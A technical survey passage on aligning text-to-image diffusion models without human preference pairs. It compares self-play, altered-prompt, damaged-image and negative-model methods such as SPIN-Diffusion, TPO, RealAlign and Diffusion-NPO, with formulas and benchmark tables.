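With a strong penalty, the model's share of bad hands moves towards 20% in shrinking steps, while with a weak one it overshoots. The next round then undoes the improvement, because bad hands are now more common among the winners than among the losers. Real training stops long before each round's optimum, so such large swings are unlikely, but no setting keeps the share stable below 20%.

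Self-play only compares how common a feature is in the winning images and in the generator's own images, so it trains the generator to draw bad hands as often as the winning images contain them. Human preference pairs don't have this limit. If people reject the picture with bad hands whenever the other picture has good ones, training continues to discourage bad hands even when they are rare.

The same comparison also captures differences unrelated to quality. If the winners have warmer colours or a different typical composition than the generator's images, the loss rewards the model for copying those too. The choice of winners therefore determines both the style of the model's images and how good they can get. One way to raise that limit is to use better winners, such as the real photographs in a later method, RealAlign.

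### Results by round

Yuan and colleagues tested SPIN-Diffusion on SD1.5 with the winning images from Pick-a-Pic. The images in their version of the dataset came from Dreamlike and a beta version of SDXL. Both models were stronger than SD1.5, so SD1.5 could improve a lot before its images matched the winning ones. The method also benefited indirectly from human preferences, because users had picked these images over others.

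The Diffusion-DPO baseline had two versions, the checkpoint that Wallace and colleagues had published and one that Yuan and colleagues trained. The table gives average scores on 500 test prompts from Pick-a-Pic.

| Model | HPSv2 | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD1.5, untuned | 0.2699 | 5.77 | 0.82 | 21.20 |
| SFT on the winners | 0.2749 | 5.95 | 1.11 | 21.45 |
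| Diffusion-DPO, published | 0.2724 | 5.86 | 0.96 | 21.59 |
| Diffusion-DPO, retrained | 0.2753 | 5.89 | 1.05 | 21.89 |
| SPIN-Diffusion, round 1 | 0.2728 | 6.12 | 1.01 | 21.67 |
| SPIN-Diffusion, round 2 | 0.2751 | 6.24 | 1.11 | 21.96 |
| SPIN-Diffusion, round 3 | 0.2759 | 6.25 | 1.12 | 22.00 |

After one round, SPIN-Diffusion scored higher than SFT on PickScore and the aesthetic score but lower on HPSv2 and ImageReward. After two rounds, it matched SFT on those two. According to the paper's abstract, the round 2 model beats methods trained on human preference data on every metric. This is true for the published Diffusion-DPO checkpoint, but the retrained one scores a negligible 0.0002 higher on HPSv2. After round 3, SPIN-Diffusion had the highest score on every metric.

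The third round, however, accounts for only about 6% of the total gain in PickScore and 2% of the gain in aesthetic score. A model approaching the ceiling would show this pattern, but so would one trained on a schedule that changes it less in later rounds.

In a separate comparison of training curves, SFT stopped improving after about 50,000 examples, with a PickScore of about 20.8 and an aesthetic score of about 5.6. SPIN-Diffusion reached a PickScore of about 21.2 and an aesthetic score of about 5.9. This supports the claim that self-generated losing examples provide a benefit that more training on winners does not.

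With the model's own images as losing examples, round 3 beat SFT on every scorer, but nearly all of the advantage was on two of them. It gained 0.55 in PickScore and 0.30 in aesthetic score, but only 0.001 in HPSv2 and 0.02 in ImageReward. Both of the scorers with larger gains have weaknesses here. PickScore was trained on the preferences of the same users whose choices supplied the winning images. The aesthetic score barely predicts those users' choices. On a sample of 500 prompts from the training set, Yuan and colleagues found that it scored the user's preferred image higher in only 51.9% of pairs, compared with 74.1% for PickScore, 62.0% for ImageReward and 61.5% for HPSv2.

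The win rates show a similar pattern, with Round 3 beating the retrained Diffusion-DPO model on 86.8% of prompts by aesthetic score, 62.4% by PickScore, 56.2% by HPSv2 and 55.8% by ImageReward. Win rates measure how often one model scores higher, but not by how much. The average PickScore gap was 0.12, which corresponds to a predicted human preference of about 53% if the averages are on the scale that PickScore uses in training.

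The way Yuan and colleagues chose the images also affects these numbers. They generated five images per prompt with each model and kept the one with the highest average of the four raw scores. HPSv2 had almost no influence on this choice, since its values differ by thousandths. The procedure was the same for all models, but it measures a model's best image out of five, and a user often sees only the first. This selection probably explains much of the difference between the untuned SD1.5's ImageReward score of 0.82 here and its −0.01 in the comparison by He and colleagues.

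The experiment also changes both the loser and the reference model. A version of Diffusion-DPO that kept the human-rejected images but updated its reference model every round might have closed part of the gap. The results were strong for early 2024, but they are for a small generator from 2022, and the winning images in its training data came from better models.

### When the model's own image is not worse

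SPIN-Diffusion assumes that the generated image is worse than the winner and never checks. That assumption is reasonable at the start if the generator is weak and the winners are good. It becomes less reasonable with each successful round, because the new checkpoint generates better images while the winners stay the same.

A simple model shows how quickly the labels deteriorate. Suppose the quality of the winners and of the generated images are both normally distributed with the same standard deviation, and let the gap be the difference between their averages, in standard deviations. The table shows how often a random generated image is better than a random winner, which makes it a false negative. The last column uses the formula from the previous section to give the average push towards the better image at zero margin, which would be 0.50 with perfect labels.

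| Gap in favour of the winners | False negatives | Average push at zero margin |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% | 0.42 |
| 1 | 24% | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 36% | 0.14 |
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| −0.5 | 64% | −0.14 |

When the generator has closed three-quarters of an initial gap of 2, more than a third of the labels are wrong and the useful push is a third of what it was. If the generator is better than the winners, as in the last row, the push reverses and training makes the images worse.

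The last row is a realistic case for strong generators such as SDXL. *Diffusion-RPO* reports that SDXL got worse after SFT on the Pick-a-Pic winners. SPIN-Diffusion with the same winners would pull SDXL in the same direction and also push it away from its own images, which are often better than the winners.

The gap in quality also varies between prompts, which an average does not show. A generator's images of a cat on a sofa may be as good as any in the dataset, while its crowded street scenes are poor. False negatives will then be common for easy prompts from the first round, even though the average gap is still wide. The experiments by Yuan and colleagues compare tuned models with one another, not with the winning images in the training data, so they do not show how many of the losing images were worse than the winners.

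### Which checkpoint makes the losers

SPIN-Diffusion always takes its losing images from the latest checkpoint and always treats them as losers. Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2024) set out to fix both of these rigid choices in *SEPPO*. Their method, first called Semi-Policy Preference Optimization (SePPO) and later renamed Self-Sampling Preference Optimization (SSPO), needs only winning images and generates the other image in each pair, as SPIN-Diffusion does.

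They compared three ways of picking the checkpoint that generates the images: using the untuned model throughout training, using the latest checkpoint, as in SPIN-Diffusion, or drawing one at random from all those saved so far. In each case, the chosen checkpoint is also the reference model for that pair.

Losers from the untuned model are the safest, because its images are the least likely to beat the winners. But their margin, measured against a reference that never changes, keeps growing during training, so the pairs contribute less and less. Images from the latest checkpoint show the faults that the model still has, and their margins start from zero each round, but they also include the most false negatives, which are losers that are actually better than the winners.

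A random draw mixes the two. If ten checkpoints are available and each is equally likely, half the losers come from the first five, so training still covers old faults that the model might otherwise relearn. Only a tenth come from the latest checkpoint. Zhang and colleagues adopted the random draw because it gives the model a wider range of examples. Random drawing reduces the share of false negatives late in training but cannot remove them, because the average checkpoint also improves during training.

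### Testing the switching rule

The other change in SSPO is a rule for doubtful losers. For each pair, it compares how well two models predict the noise on the winner: the model in training and the checkpoint that generated the other image. If

$$\|\epsilon^w - \epsilon_\theta(x_t^w)\|^2 < \|\epsilon^w - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t^w)\|^2$$

the model in training is ahead on the winner, and the method applies DPO with the generated image as the loser. Otherwise it switches to what Zhang and colleagues call SFT. In this branch the model trains towards the winner and also towards the generated image, which ordinary SFT on the winners would not include.

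The reasoning is that a checkpoint with a low error on the winner would readily produce images like it. If the checkpoint has a lower error on the winner than the current model, its own image may be good enough to learn from. This is a weak test of a particular image because neither side of the inequality contains the generated image, though it would be a sensible way to compare two generators. Suppose the checkpoint generates four pictures for a prompt, one excellent and three with broken anatomy. The test gives the same result for all four if the winner, time step and noise are the same.

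The verdict can therefore be wrong in both directions:

| | Generated image is worse than the winner | Generated image is as good or better |
|---|---|---|
| Current model is ahead on the winner | DPO with a correct label | DPO with a false negative |
| Checkpoint is ahead on the winner | Training towards a poor image | Training towards a good image |

The rule compares two generators, but whether a generated image is a false negative depends on how it compares with the winner. Regardless of which generator has the lower error, a generated image is almost certainly worse than the winner if both generators are poor, and about half of the generated images are false negatives if both generators produce images as good as the winners.

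The timing is also unfavourable, because the rule selects DPO for more and more pairs as the checkpoints improve and false negatives become more common. This happens when training works as intended, since the current model's error on the winners falls below that of the older checkpoints. Each comparison is also noisy because it uses a single time step and noise sample. A recent checkpoint differs very little from the current model, so chance can easily decide which has the lower error.

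Even so, the rule made a large difference. Without it, the model always treated its own images as losers, and Zhang and colleagues found that all four of their automatic scores fell below those of plain SFT, which trains only on the winners. This contrasts with the third-round results of SPIN-Diffusion, though the two methods choose their checkpoints differently. The benefit of self-generated losers over SFT evidently depends on how the developer uses them.

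If the rule is so poor at recognising false negatives, it most likely helps by keeping the noise error on the winner from rising too far. Fu and colleagues showed that Diffusion-DPO often raises this error on both images. When the current model's error on the winner exceeds the checkpoint's, the switching rule stops pushing the model away from the generated image and trains it on the winner until the error has come back down. This would be useful even if every generated image were a true loser.

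Another ablation fits this explanation. When Zhang and colleagues removed the generated image from the SFT branch, leaving only the winner, the scores hardly changed. If the rule had been selecting images worth learning from, removing them should have lowered the scores. This evidence is not conclusive, because a model may learn little from its own images even when they are good, since it can already produce them. The result does show that the extra image is unnecessary, and leaving it out avoids some of the risk of collapse that comes with training a model on its own outputs.

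Using both the random draw and the rule, Zhang and colleagues report better results than all earlier methods on their text-to-image benchmarks, and good results for video. The ablations suggest that much of this improvement comes from using the rule to decide when not to push the model away from its own images. People could test the rule directly by comparing the generated images with the winners and checking how often it was right. Researchers outside the two teams have since used both SPIN-Diffusion and SePPO as baselines, for example in *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026), which proposes a form of Nash preference optimisation.

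### Checking the loser when the task is narrow

False negatives are easier to avoid if the developer cares about one property that software can check. In *DesignDiffusion*, Wang, Bao and colleagues (2025) trained a generator to make posters, logos, flyers and similar designs with correctly spelled text. They first fine-tuned SDXL on a million professional designs, adding a separate input token for each character so that the network receives a word's spelling as well as the word itself.

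The fine-tuned model then went through a single round of self-play. The winners were real designs from the training data. For each prompt, the model generated ten candidates, a multimodal model read the text in each, and the candidate with the worst text became the loser. Wang and colleagues chose the worst candidate to avoid using good images as losers. The loss was ordinary Diffusion-DPO with the fine-tuned model as the fixed reference.

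Using the worst of ten images as the losing example is very effective when the generator is already fairly reliable. If it spells the text correctly 70% of the time, a single random image will be a false negative for spelling 70% of the time. The worst of ten independent images has correct spelling only if all ten do, which happens less than 3% of the time. Unlike the rule in SSPO, this procedure examines the generated image itself.

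One drawback of this selection is that the worst candidate may be so garbled that the model quickly learns to separate it from the winner. The selection also considers only the text, so a loser with bad spelling may have a better layout or more attractive colours than the real design, and the loss will push the model away from those as well. Wang and colleagues limited how much the model changed by using a tiny learning rate of $10^{-8}$ and only 1,500 pairs. They report that self-play improved both text accuracy and overall image quality.

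### Learning from failures alone

*ERUDIFF* (Guo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) aims to correct image generators that lack world knowledge. Given the prompt "Albert Einstein's favourite musical instrument", for example, a generator should draw a violin, even though the prompt doesn't mention one. Large collections of correct pictures for such prompts are scarce, so developers may have no winning examples to train on.

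Their method, EruDiff, has two parts. In the main part, which needs only pairs of texts, the model learns to respond to the indirect prompt as it would to an explicit prompt that names the violin. The model also makes mistakes on explicit prompts. To correct these, Guo and colleagues train it on a set of its own failed images, without any winning images.

They call this negative-only reinforcement learning. It is a variant of Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single examples marked as good or bad and so does not require pairs. For a failed image with implicit reward $\hat r$, the model maximises

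$$\sigma\big(-(\hat r - Q)\big)$$

where $Q$ is a reference point, computed as an average implicit reward and never allowed below zero. The model raises this value by getting worse at denoising the failed image relative to the reference model.

The logistic function limits how large the push can grow. With $Q$ at zero, its slope is 0.25 at an implicit reward of zero and about 0.02 at −4. A failure that the model has largely unlearned therefore has little further effect, much like a pair with a wide margin in Diffusion-DPO.

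But the loss doesn't indicate what the model should draw instead. If the prompt asks for a violin and the failed image shows a guitar, the model can move away from the guitar by drawing a violin, a trumpet or a grey blur, and all three lower the loss. There is also no winner whose noise error could serve as a warning. The failures have to be genuine because, without a winner, nothing offsets the push against a good image that ends up in the set by mistake.

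In every training step, Guo and colleagues first align indirect prompts with explicit ones, then apply the correction based on failures. The failed images are used only for the correction, and the model learns what a good picture looks like from the untuned generator's response to explicit prompts. In a fifth of the steps, the alignment uses an explicit prompt or a simple phrase such as "Albert Einstein" on both sides, which preserves the generator's existing knowledge. They report that EruDiff as a whole improved FLUX and Qwen-Image, which are much newer than Stable Diffusion, on tests of scientific and general knowledge.

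## Damaged images and mismatched prompts as losing examples

A generator's own image, used as the losing example, can turn out better than the winning one. Developers can avoid this by starting from a good image with a fitting caption, then either damaging the image or changing the caption so that it fits less well. If they blur a sharp photograph, for example, nobody has to judge which version is better.

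The fault added to a damaged image may be one the generator never makes. A generator that already draws sharp pictures gains little from blurred losing examples, because easy pairs soon stop contributing to training. Subtler damage looks more like a real mistake, but it may leave the image as good as the original.

Three methods handle this trade-off differently. Self-supervised DPO takes its losing examples from the training data. Text Preference Optimization uses a language model to rewrite the prompts. RealAlign uses both damaged photographs and the generator's own images.

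### Another image from the same dataset

Peng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Supervised Direct Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, replace human ranking with pairs that the training code makes as it runs. Each winner is a training image with its own prompt. The code makes the loser by lowering the visual quality or by breaking the match between image and text. To break the match, according to Peng and colleagues, it is enough to draw another image at random from the training data. For the prompt "a marine iguana on a surfboard", the winner shows the iguana and the loser might show a robot, which may be an excellent picture but doesn't match the prompt.

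The method needs the same data as SFT, one image per prompt, but each training step processes two images instead of one. False negatives, where the randomly drawn losing image actually fits the prompt, are rare if the dataset is large and varied. Pick-a-Pic has so many prompts that a random draw will almost never return an image made for the same prompt, though a vague prompt such as "a photo of a woman" fits many images made for other prompts. False negatives would be far more common in a dataset of a few hundred pictures of one subject.

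An earlier preprint presented the method as an improvement on SFT. The method combined the ordinary SFT loss, which works on pixel detail, with a preference loss for the image as a whole. The conference paper presents it as a replacement for human-ranked pairs. The preprint's tests support the later view, because removing the SFT loss hardly changed the results for SD1.5. PickScore went from 21.23 to 21.26 and ImageReward from 0.71 to 0.68.

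The preprint also compared the method with SFT and Diffusion-DPO on Pick-a-Pic test prompts. The CLIP score in this table measures the similarity between CLIP's vectors for the prompt and the image.

| Model | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward | CLIP score | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD1.5, untuned | 20.57 | 26.17 | −0.15 | 32.58 | 5.32 |
| SFT | 21.10 | 27.03 | 0.45 | 33.75 | 5.64 |
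| Diffusion-DPO | 20.91 | 26.46 | 0.04 | 33.19 | 5.41 |
| Self-supervised DPO | 21.23 | 27.33 | 0.71 | 34.79 | 5.64 |
| SDXL, untuned | 22.10 | 26.83 | 0.51 | 35.86 | 6.00 |
| SFT | 21.48 | 26.67 | 0.31 | 35.67 | 5.78 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 22.57 | 27.30 | 0.81 | 37.30 | 5.99 |
| Self-supervised DPO | 22.34 | 27.89 | 1.04 | 37.53 | 6.00 |

On SD1.5, self-supervised DPO beat Diffusion-DPO on every scorer. On SDXL, it was clearly ahead on HPSv2 and ImageReward but behind on PickScore, where it scored higher than the untuned model on 60.8% of prompts, compared with 72.6% for Diffusion-DPO. Human labels should help most on PickScore, because PickScore and Diffusion-DPO were both trained on choices by Pick-a-Pic users.

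### What a random loser can teach

The SDXL results are surprising at first. SFT on these images lowered every score, but self-supervised DPO used the same images without doing harm. The likely reason is that its winners and losers come from the same collection, so whatever the images have in common cancels out. For a perfectly flexible model with unlimited pairs, the loss is lowest when

$$p_\theta(x|c) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(x|c)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x|c)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

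The numerator is how common an image is among those for the prompt, and the denominator is how common it is in the whole dataset. Suppose 90% of images for watercolour prompts are watercolours, compared with 3% of the whole dataset. Watercolours are then 30 times as common among the winners as among the losers, so training strongly favours them for those prompts. If 20% of images have badly drawn hands whatever the prompt, the ratio is 1, and training neither favours nor discourages badly drawn hands.

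By Bayes' rule, the fraction is proportional to the probability of the prompt given the image. A higher guidance scale also favours images from which the prompt is easy to infer, so this training should act somewhat like a permanent increase in guidance. The SDXL results fit this explanation, since all the scores that depend on the prompt rose, while the aesthetic score, which depends only on the image, stayed at 6.00. SD1.5's aesthetic score did rise, even without the SFT loss. Many Pick-a-Pic prompts include phrases such as "highly detailed" that describe a polished look, so following the prompts more closely may also make the images prettier.

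Peng and colleagues credit the gains to the greater variety of comparisons, but variety cannot be the whole explanation. They also made losers by damaging the winner in two ways, and both did worse than SFT. One method blurred the winner by shrinking it to a quarter of its size and enlarging it again. The other divided it into an 8 × 8 grid and swapped two cells at random, which allows 2,016 different losers for each image. ImageReward for SD1.5 was 0.04 with blurred losers and 0.24 with swapped cells, compared with 0.45 for SFT and 0.71 for random images.

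The preprint concludes that heavily degraded losers harm preference learning. How much a loser shares with the winner probably matters too. Swapping two of an image's 64 cells leaves the other 62 in place, and at the noisier time steps a blurred image is almost indistinguishable from the sharp one. Pushing the model away from such a loser also pushes it away from the winner, and the only gain is that the model learns to avoid a fault it rarely had.

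### A wrong prompt for the same image

A random image is usually wrong in every respect, so training against one cannot teach a generator the difference between a cat inside a box and a cat outside it. *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs* (Cheng Xian, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces Text Preference Optimization (TPO), which changes the prompt instead of the image. TPO pairs each image with its original caption $c^w$ and a slightly wrong caption $c^l$. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google language model, writes the wrong captions without any involvement from the generator.

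Gemini may change the objects or their number, their properties or style, their arrangement or movement, or the setting, weather and light. It must make only one change, which should alter the prompt's meaning while keeping the resulting images hard to tell apart. This makes the pairs difficult, but an altered prompt may still describe the image. For example, some permitted edits only add descriptive detail that could easily be true of the picture.

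The DPO version of the method, TDPO, asks which prompt better fits the image. Its derivation starts from the probability of a prompt given an image and applies Bayes' rule:

$$p_\theta(c|x) = \frac{p_\theta(x|c)\,p(c)}{p_\theta(x)}$$

Cheng Xian and colleagues assume that tuning does not affect $p(c)$, how common the prompt is. Tuning does affect $p_\theta(x)$, but this term is the same for both prompts because the image is the same, so it cancels in the comparison. What remains is the familiar probability of the image given each prompt, and the loss becomes

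$$L = -\log \sigma\Big(-\kappa\Big[\big(\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c^w)\|^2 - \|\epsilon - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t, c^w)\|^2\big) - \big(\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c^l)\|^2 - \|\epsilon - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t, c^l)\|^2\big)\Big]\Big)$$

This is the Diffusion-DPO loss with one noisy image and two prompts instead of two noisy images and one prompt. The model lowers the loss by predicting the noise better with the right prompt than with the wrong one. Since the image is the same, any difference between the two predictions comes from the changed words.

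As with Diffusion-DPO, the loss can fall while the model gets worse on both prompts. Cheng Xian and colleagues found that image quality deteriorated after several hundred steps. They therefore capped the trained model's error on the wrong prompt, as counted in the loss, at the reference model's error plus a fixed allowance. If the reference error is 0.0500 and the allowance is 0.0010, raising the error above 0.0510 doesn't lower the loss further, and the model can then lower it only by denoising the image better with the right prompt.

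The second version, TKTO, applies KTO to combinations of image and prompt. For a matching prompt, training maximises $\sigma(\hat r - Q)$, and for a mismatched prompt it maximises $\sigma(-(\hat r - Q))$, as EruDiff does for a failed image. Because KTO needs no pairs, one image can have any number of wrong prompts. The cap applies to the mismatched prompts here too.

### Altered prompts against the generator's own images

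The TPO experiments include a direct test of self-generated losers. Cheng Xian and colleagues first fine-tuned SD1.5 on a large collection of captioned images made by DALL·E 3, a much stronger generator from OpenAI. They then trained it further on 100,000 of those images, paired with different kinds of losers. In one control, the fine-tuned SD1.5 generated the loser from the original prompt, which is close to one round of SPIN-Diffusion. In other controls, the fine-tuned SD1.5 or the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium generated the loser from the altered prompt.

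The table shows how often each model beat the untuned SD1.5 on PartiPrompts, in per cent:

| Training and losing example | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only, the starting point | 69.1 | 63.3 | 73.8 | 52.4 |
| Diffusion-DPO, own image from the original prompt | 69.9 | 46.4 | 63.3 | 52.3 |
| Diffusion-DPO, own image from the altered prompt | 71.1 | 49.9 | 64.9 | 54.1 |
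| Diffusion-DPO, SD3.5 Medium image from the altered prompt | 71.9 | 64.1 | 73.4 | 48.7 |
| TDPO, altered prompt | 74.6 | 70.2 | 78.8 | 57.3 |
| Diffusion-KTO, own image from the original prompt | 73.3 | 64.1 | 70.6 | 52.2 |
| TKTO, altered prompt | 73.6 | 70.6 | 77.3 | 57.3 |

Diffusion-DPO with the generator's own images made the model clearly worse than its starting point on HPSv2 and ImageReward across all four prompt sets in the study. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar decline when they always treated the model's own images as losers. False negatives are an unlikely cause here, since SD1.5 seldom produces a better image than DALL·E 3.

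The loss function seems to be a large part of the problem. With the same losers, Diffusion-KTO scored 64.1 on HPSv2 and Diffusion-DPO scored 46.4. Cheng Xian and colleagues also describe the cap on the loser's error only for their own two methods, so some of TDPO's lead over Diffusion-DPO may come from the cap rather than the altered prompts.

The fairer comparison is therefore between TKTO and Diffusion-KTO. TKTO won on HPSv2, ImageReward and the CLIP score on all four prompt sets, often by about five points. On PickScore and the aesthetic score, each method won on two sets. Training with altered prompts thus produced images that matched the text better but were not consistently more attractive, as one would expect when the negatives differ only in wording.

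When the losing examples came from SD3.5 Medium instead, HPSv2 and ImageReward scores stayed close to the starting point, but on three of the four prompt sets the tuned model lost to the untuned SD1.5 on CLIP score more often than it won. An SD3.5 Medium image of a slightly altered prompt still shows most of what the original prompt describes, probably more accurately than an SD1.5 image would, so a model trained to avoid it also unlearns much of the correct content.

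Tests of individual edits show that wrong labels matter for prompts too. Leaving out changes to objects and their number reduced the CLIP score win rate in both versions of TPO, but leaving out changes to spatial arrangement slightly improved TKTO overall. Cheng Xian and colleagues suggest that words such as "left" and "right" are ambiguous when the prompt does not fix the viewpoint, so some prompts labeled as wrong may have been correct. Making two or three changes to a prompt instead of one had no consistent effect.

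They also trained TPO on the winning images from Pick-a-Pic and compared its results with published ones for methods that train on human preferences. TDPO beat Diffusion-DPO on seven of eight measures. But SFT on the same dataset reached an HPSv2 win rate of 84.2% on Pick-a-Pic prompts, compared with 75.8% for TDPO, and Diffusion-KTO with human labels did much better than TKTO on HPSv2. The figures for the other methods came from a different paper, so differences in setup may explain part of these gaps.

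### Photographs against damaged copies

Random images and altered prompts teach a generator to match the prompt, but they do little to improve visual quality. In *When Preference Labels Fall Short*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) address quality with a method called RealAlign. They argue that even the preferred image in a Pick-a-Pic pair often contains artefacts, so they use professional photographs as winners.

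To make a loser, the method first uses a saliency model to find the part of the photograph that catches the eye. An inpainting model, which fills a masked area with new content, then redraws that part from the caption and leaves the background unchanged. The default inpainting model is based on SD1.5 and often draws the new part badly, so the loser contains mistakes that image generators make, unlike a blurred photograph.

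Training has two stages:

1. The generator learns to favour the photographs over images from the current model. This resembles SPIN-Diffusion, but the losers stay up to date throughout training. The loss stops falling once the photograph's improvement in noise error is 0.001 larger than the generated image's, so pairs that the model already separates have no effect.
2. The generator trains on the photographs and their damaged copies with ordinary Diffusion-DPO. The result of the first stage is the reference model.

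Chen and colleagues tested each stage separately on SD1.5. HPSv3 in the table is a successor to HPSv2, and DeQA rates an image's technical quality.

| Training | PickScore | HPSv3 | DeQA | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 20.65 | 5.98 | 3.70 | 5.48 |
| Own images as losers (stage 1) | 20.87 | 6.83 | 3.75 | 5.57 |
| Damaged copies as losers (stage 2) | 20.74 | 6.11 | 3.93 | 5.52 |
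| Both stages | 21.04 | 7.33 | 3.96 | 5.64 |

Using the generator's own images as losing examples produced most of the gain on the preference scorers, while using damaged copies produced nearly all of the gain in technical quality. The stages also differ in their loss and number of steps, so the losing examples may not explain the whole difference. The pattern still makes sense, because the model's own images differ from photographs in style, composition and content, whereas a damaged copy differs only in how well one part is drawn.

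Chen and colleagues then kept the first stage and replaced the damaged copies in the second with complete images that SD1.5 generated from the photographs' captions. Complete images and damaged copies gave nearly the same PickScore (21.05 and 21.04) and DeQA (4.00 and 3.96), but damaged copies did better on HPSv3 (7.33 against 7.09). Using Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for the inpainting brought no benefit and lowered PickScore to 20.96, perhaps because a better generator does less damage. Neither kind of loser was clearly better, but every version had already trained against the model's own images in the first stage.

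### Results with 512 pairs

RealAlign used only 512 pairs for its main results, compared with 851,000 human-labelled pairs for Diffusion-DPO. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the two methods were almost equal on PickScore (21.04 and 21.03), and RealAlign led on the other five scorers. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, it led by 12.77 to 10.79 on HPSv3 and by 4.26 to 3.96 on DeQA. Diffusion-DPO lowered the base model's DeQA score from 4.09 to 3.96, possibly because the Pick-a-Pic images it trained on come from older and weaker generators.

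More human judgement went into the pairs than their small number suggests. Photography platforms had already selected the pictures for their looks. Chen and colleagues began with 25,096 of them and kept the 10,475 most colourful. They then used PickScore, a model trained on human choices, to discard every pair in which the original did not score clearly higher than the damaged copy. This removed over 60% of the pairs, so deliberate damage often did not lower the score enough. From the remaining 4,041 pairs, they kept the 512 whose photographs had the highest PickScore.

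Without any of this selection, RealAlign raised PickScore by 0.23 and ImageReward by 0.06. Diffusion-DPO raised them by more, 0.38 and 0.17, but RealAlign still led on HPSv3 and DeQA. Selecting the 512 photographs with the highest PickScore increased RealAlign's PickScore gain to 0.40. The HPSv3 lead also calls for some caution because that scorer and the photographs come from the same research project.

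In a small study, human judges also preferred RealAlign to Diffusion-DPO overall. The 18 participants compared images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 60 prompts, and the majority decided each comparison. RealAlign won 9 of 15 anime prompts and 10 of 15 concept-art prompts, the two categories furthest from photography, so the photographs did not make the model worse at other styles. On DPG-Bench, which checks images against the details of long prompts, RealAlign scored 85.43, compared with 84.71 for Diffusion-DPO and 83.40 for the untuned model.

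Chen and colleagues also replaced the photographs they used as winners with popular AI-generated images from Civitai, a site for sharing such images. SD1.5 then scored higher on all six scorers. These scorers were trained largely on generated images and may be biased towards their look, so the result does not prove that generated winners are better. Still, the choice of winners affected the scores more than the kind of second-stage loser did. Replacing the photographs raised PickScore by 0.53 and HPSv3 by 1.34, while varying the losers changed them by at most 0.09 and 0.24.

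## Training a deliberately worse model to steer away from

In the methods described so far, every losing example changes the generator's weights, so a badly chosen loser can damage the final model. Another group of methods trains a second, deliberately worse model and usually leaves the generator unchanged. While making an image, the generator steers away from what the worse model would draw. Most diffusion models can do this without a new mechanism, because they already steer away from a second prediction at every step.

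### Classifier-free guidance

The steering technique is called classifier-free guidance. At each denoising step, the model predicts the noise twice: once with the prompt $c$, and once with a second input $c'$, which is usually an empty prompt or a list of things the user does not want. The sampler then combines the two predictions:

$$\hat\epsilon = (\omega+1)\,\epsilon_{\text{pos}}(x_t, t, c) - \omega\,\epsilon_{\text{neg}}(x_t, t, c')$$

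The guidance strength $\omega$ sets how far the result moves away from the negative prediction. Normally both predictions come from the same network, but the formula does not require this.

A noise prediction consists of many thousands of numbers. Suppose that for one of them the positive prediction is 0.50 and the negative prediction is 0.40. With $\omega = 4$, the guided value is $5 \times 0.50 - 4 \times 0.40 = 0.90$. If a worse model instead gives a negative prediction of 0.38, the guided value becomes 0.98. Changing the negative prediction by 0.02 moves the result by 0.08, so a small difference between the two models has a large effect.

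Guidance roughly multiplies an image's probability by $(p_{\text{pos}}/p_{\text{neg}})^\omega$. If the positive and negative predictions make badly drawn hands equally likely, the ratio is 1 and guidance doesn't reduce them. A negative model that draws bad hands more often steers the sampler away from them.

The two models' predictions must still be mostly similar. If they were independent random noise, each with a variance of 1, the guided prediction would have a variance of $2\omega^2 + 2\omega + 1$, which is 41 at $\omega = 4$. The negative model should therefore be a slightly worse version of the generator.

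### Swapping winners and losers

Wang, Shui and colleagues (2025) noted in *Diffusion-NPO* that preference tuning normally produces one improved set of weights, which makes both the positive and negative predictions. Both improve, which weakens the contrast between them. In a first test, they used SD1.5 tuned with Diffusion-DPO as the positive model and a mix of 60% tuned and 40% original weights as the negative model. The pictures scored better than those from the tuned model alone.

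Negative Preference Optimisation (NPO, an abbreviation it shares with Nash preference optimisation, a different method) trains the negative model directly. It uses the Diffusion-DPO loss with winner and loser swapped, so the negative model gets better at denoising the images people rejected. Developers who tune with a scorer instead of pairs can reverse the scores. Neither version needs new data.

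The negative model's final weights are a mixture:

$$\theta_{\text{neg}} = \theta + \alpha\eta + \beta\delta$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the untuned weights, $\eta$ for the change from ordinary preference tuning and $\delta$ for the change from swapped tuning. The factors $\alpha$ and $\beta$ lie between 0 and 1. Including $\eta$ keeps the negative model close to the positive one, which also contains $\eta$.

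Another experiment shows why this closeness matters. Autoguidance, an earlier technique, steers a model away from a weaker version of itself. When Wang and colleagues steered the tuned SD1.5 away from the untuned one, PickScore rose from 21.12 to 21.26, but HPSv2 fell from 27.19 to 26.96 and ImageReward from 0.27 to 0.13. With Negative Preference Optimisation, all three scores rose, to 21.58, 27.60 and 0.31.

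The extra training might have been better spent on more Diffusion-DPO, so they tested that too:

| Training of SD1.5 | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO, 2,000 steps | 21.00 | 27.17 | 0.26 | 5.63 |
| Diffusion-DPO, 14,000 steps | 21.19 | 27.37 | 0.40 | 5.66 |
| Diffusion-DPO, 20,000 steps | 21.05 | 27.10 | 0.32 | 5.63 |
| Diffusion-DPO and a negative model, 2,000 steps each | 21.47 | 27.46 | 0.31 | 5.77 |

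Wang and colleagues point out that Diffusion-DPO trained for 20,000 steps scored lower than the two models together on PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic score, despite five times as much training. Longer Diffusion-DPO training scored higher on ImageReward, by a wide margin at 14,000 steps.

On SDXL, the negative model worked best when added to preference tuning. It raised the untuned model's PickScore from 22.06 to 22.32, while Diffusion-DPO alone reached 22.57 and the two together reached 22.69. The paper also reports that Negative Preference Optimisation beat plain SDXL on 82% of prompts by PickScore. This comparison makes the method look stronger than it was on its own, because the average scores given there are those of the combined method, and Diffusion-DPO alone accounts for 0.51 of the 0.63 gain.

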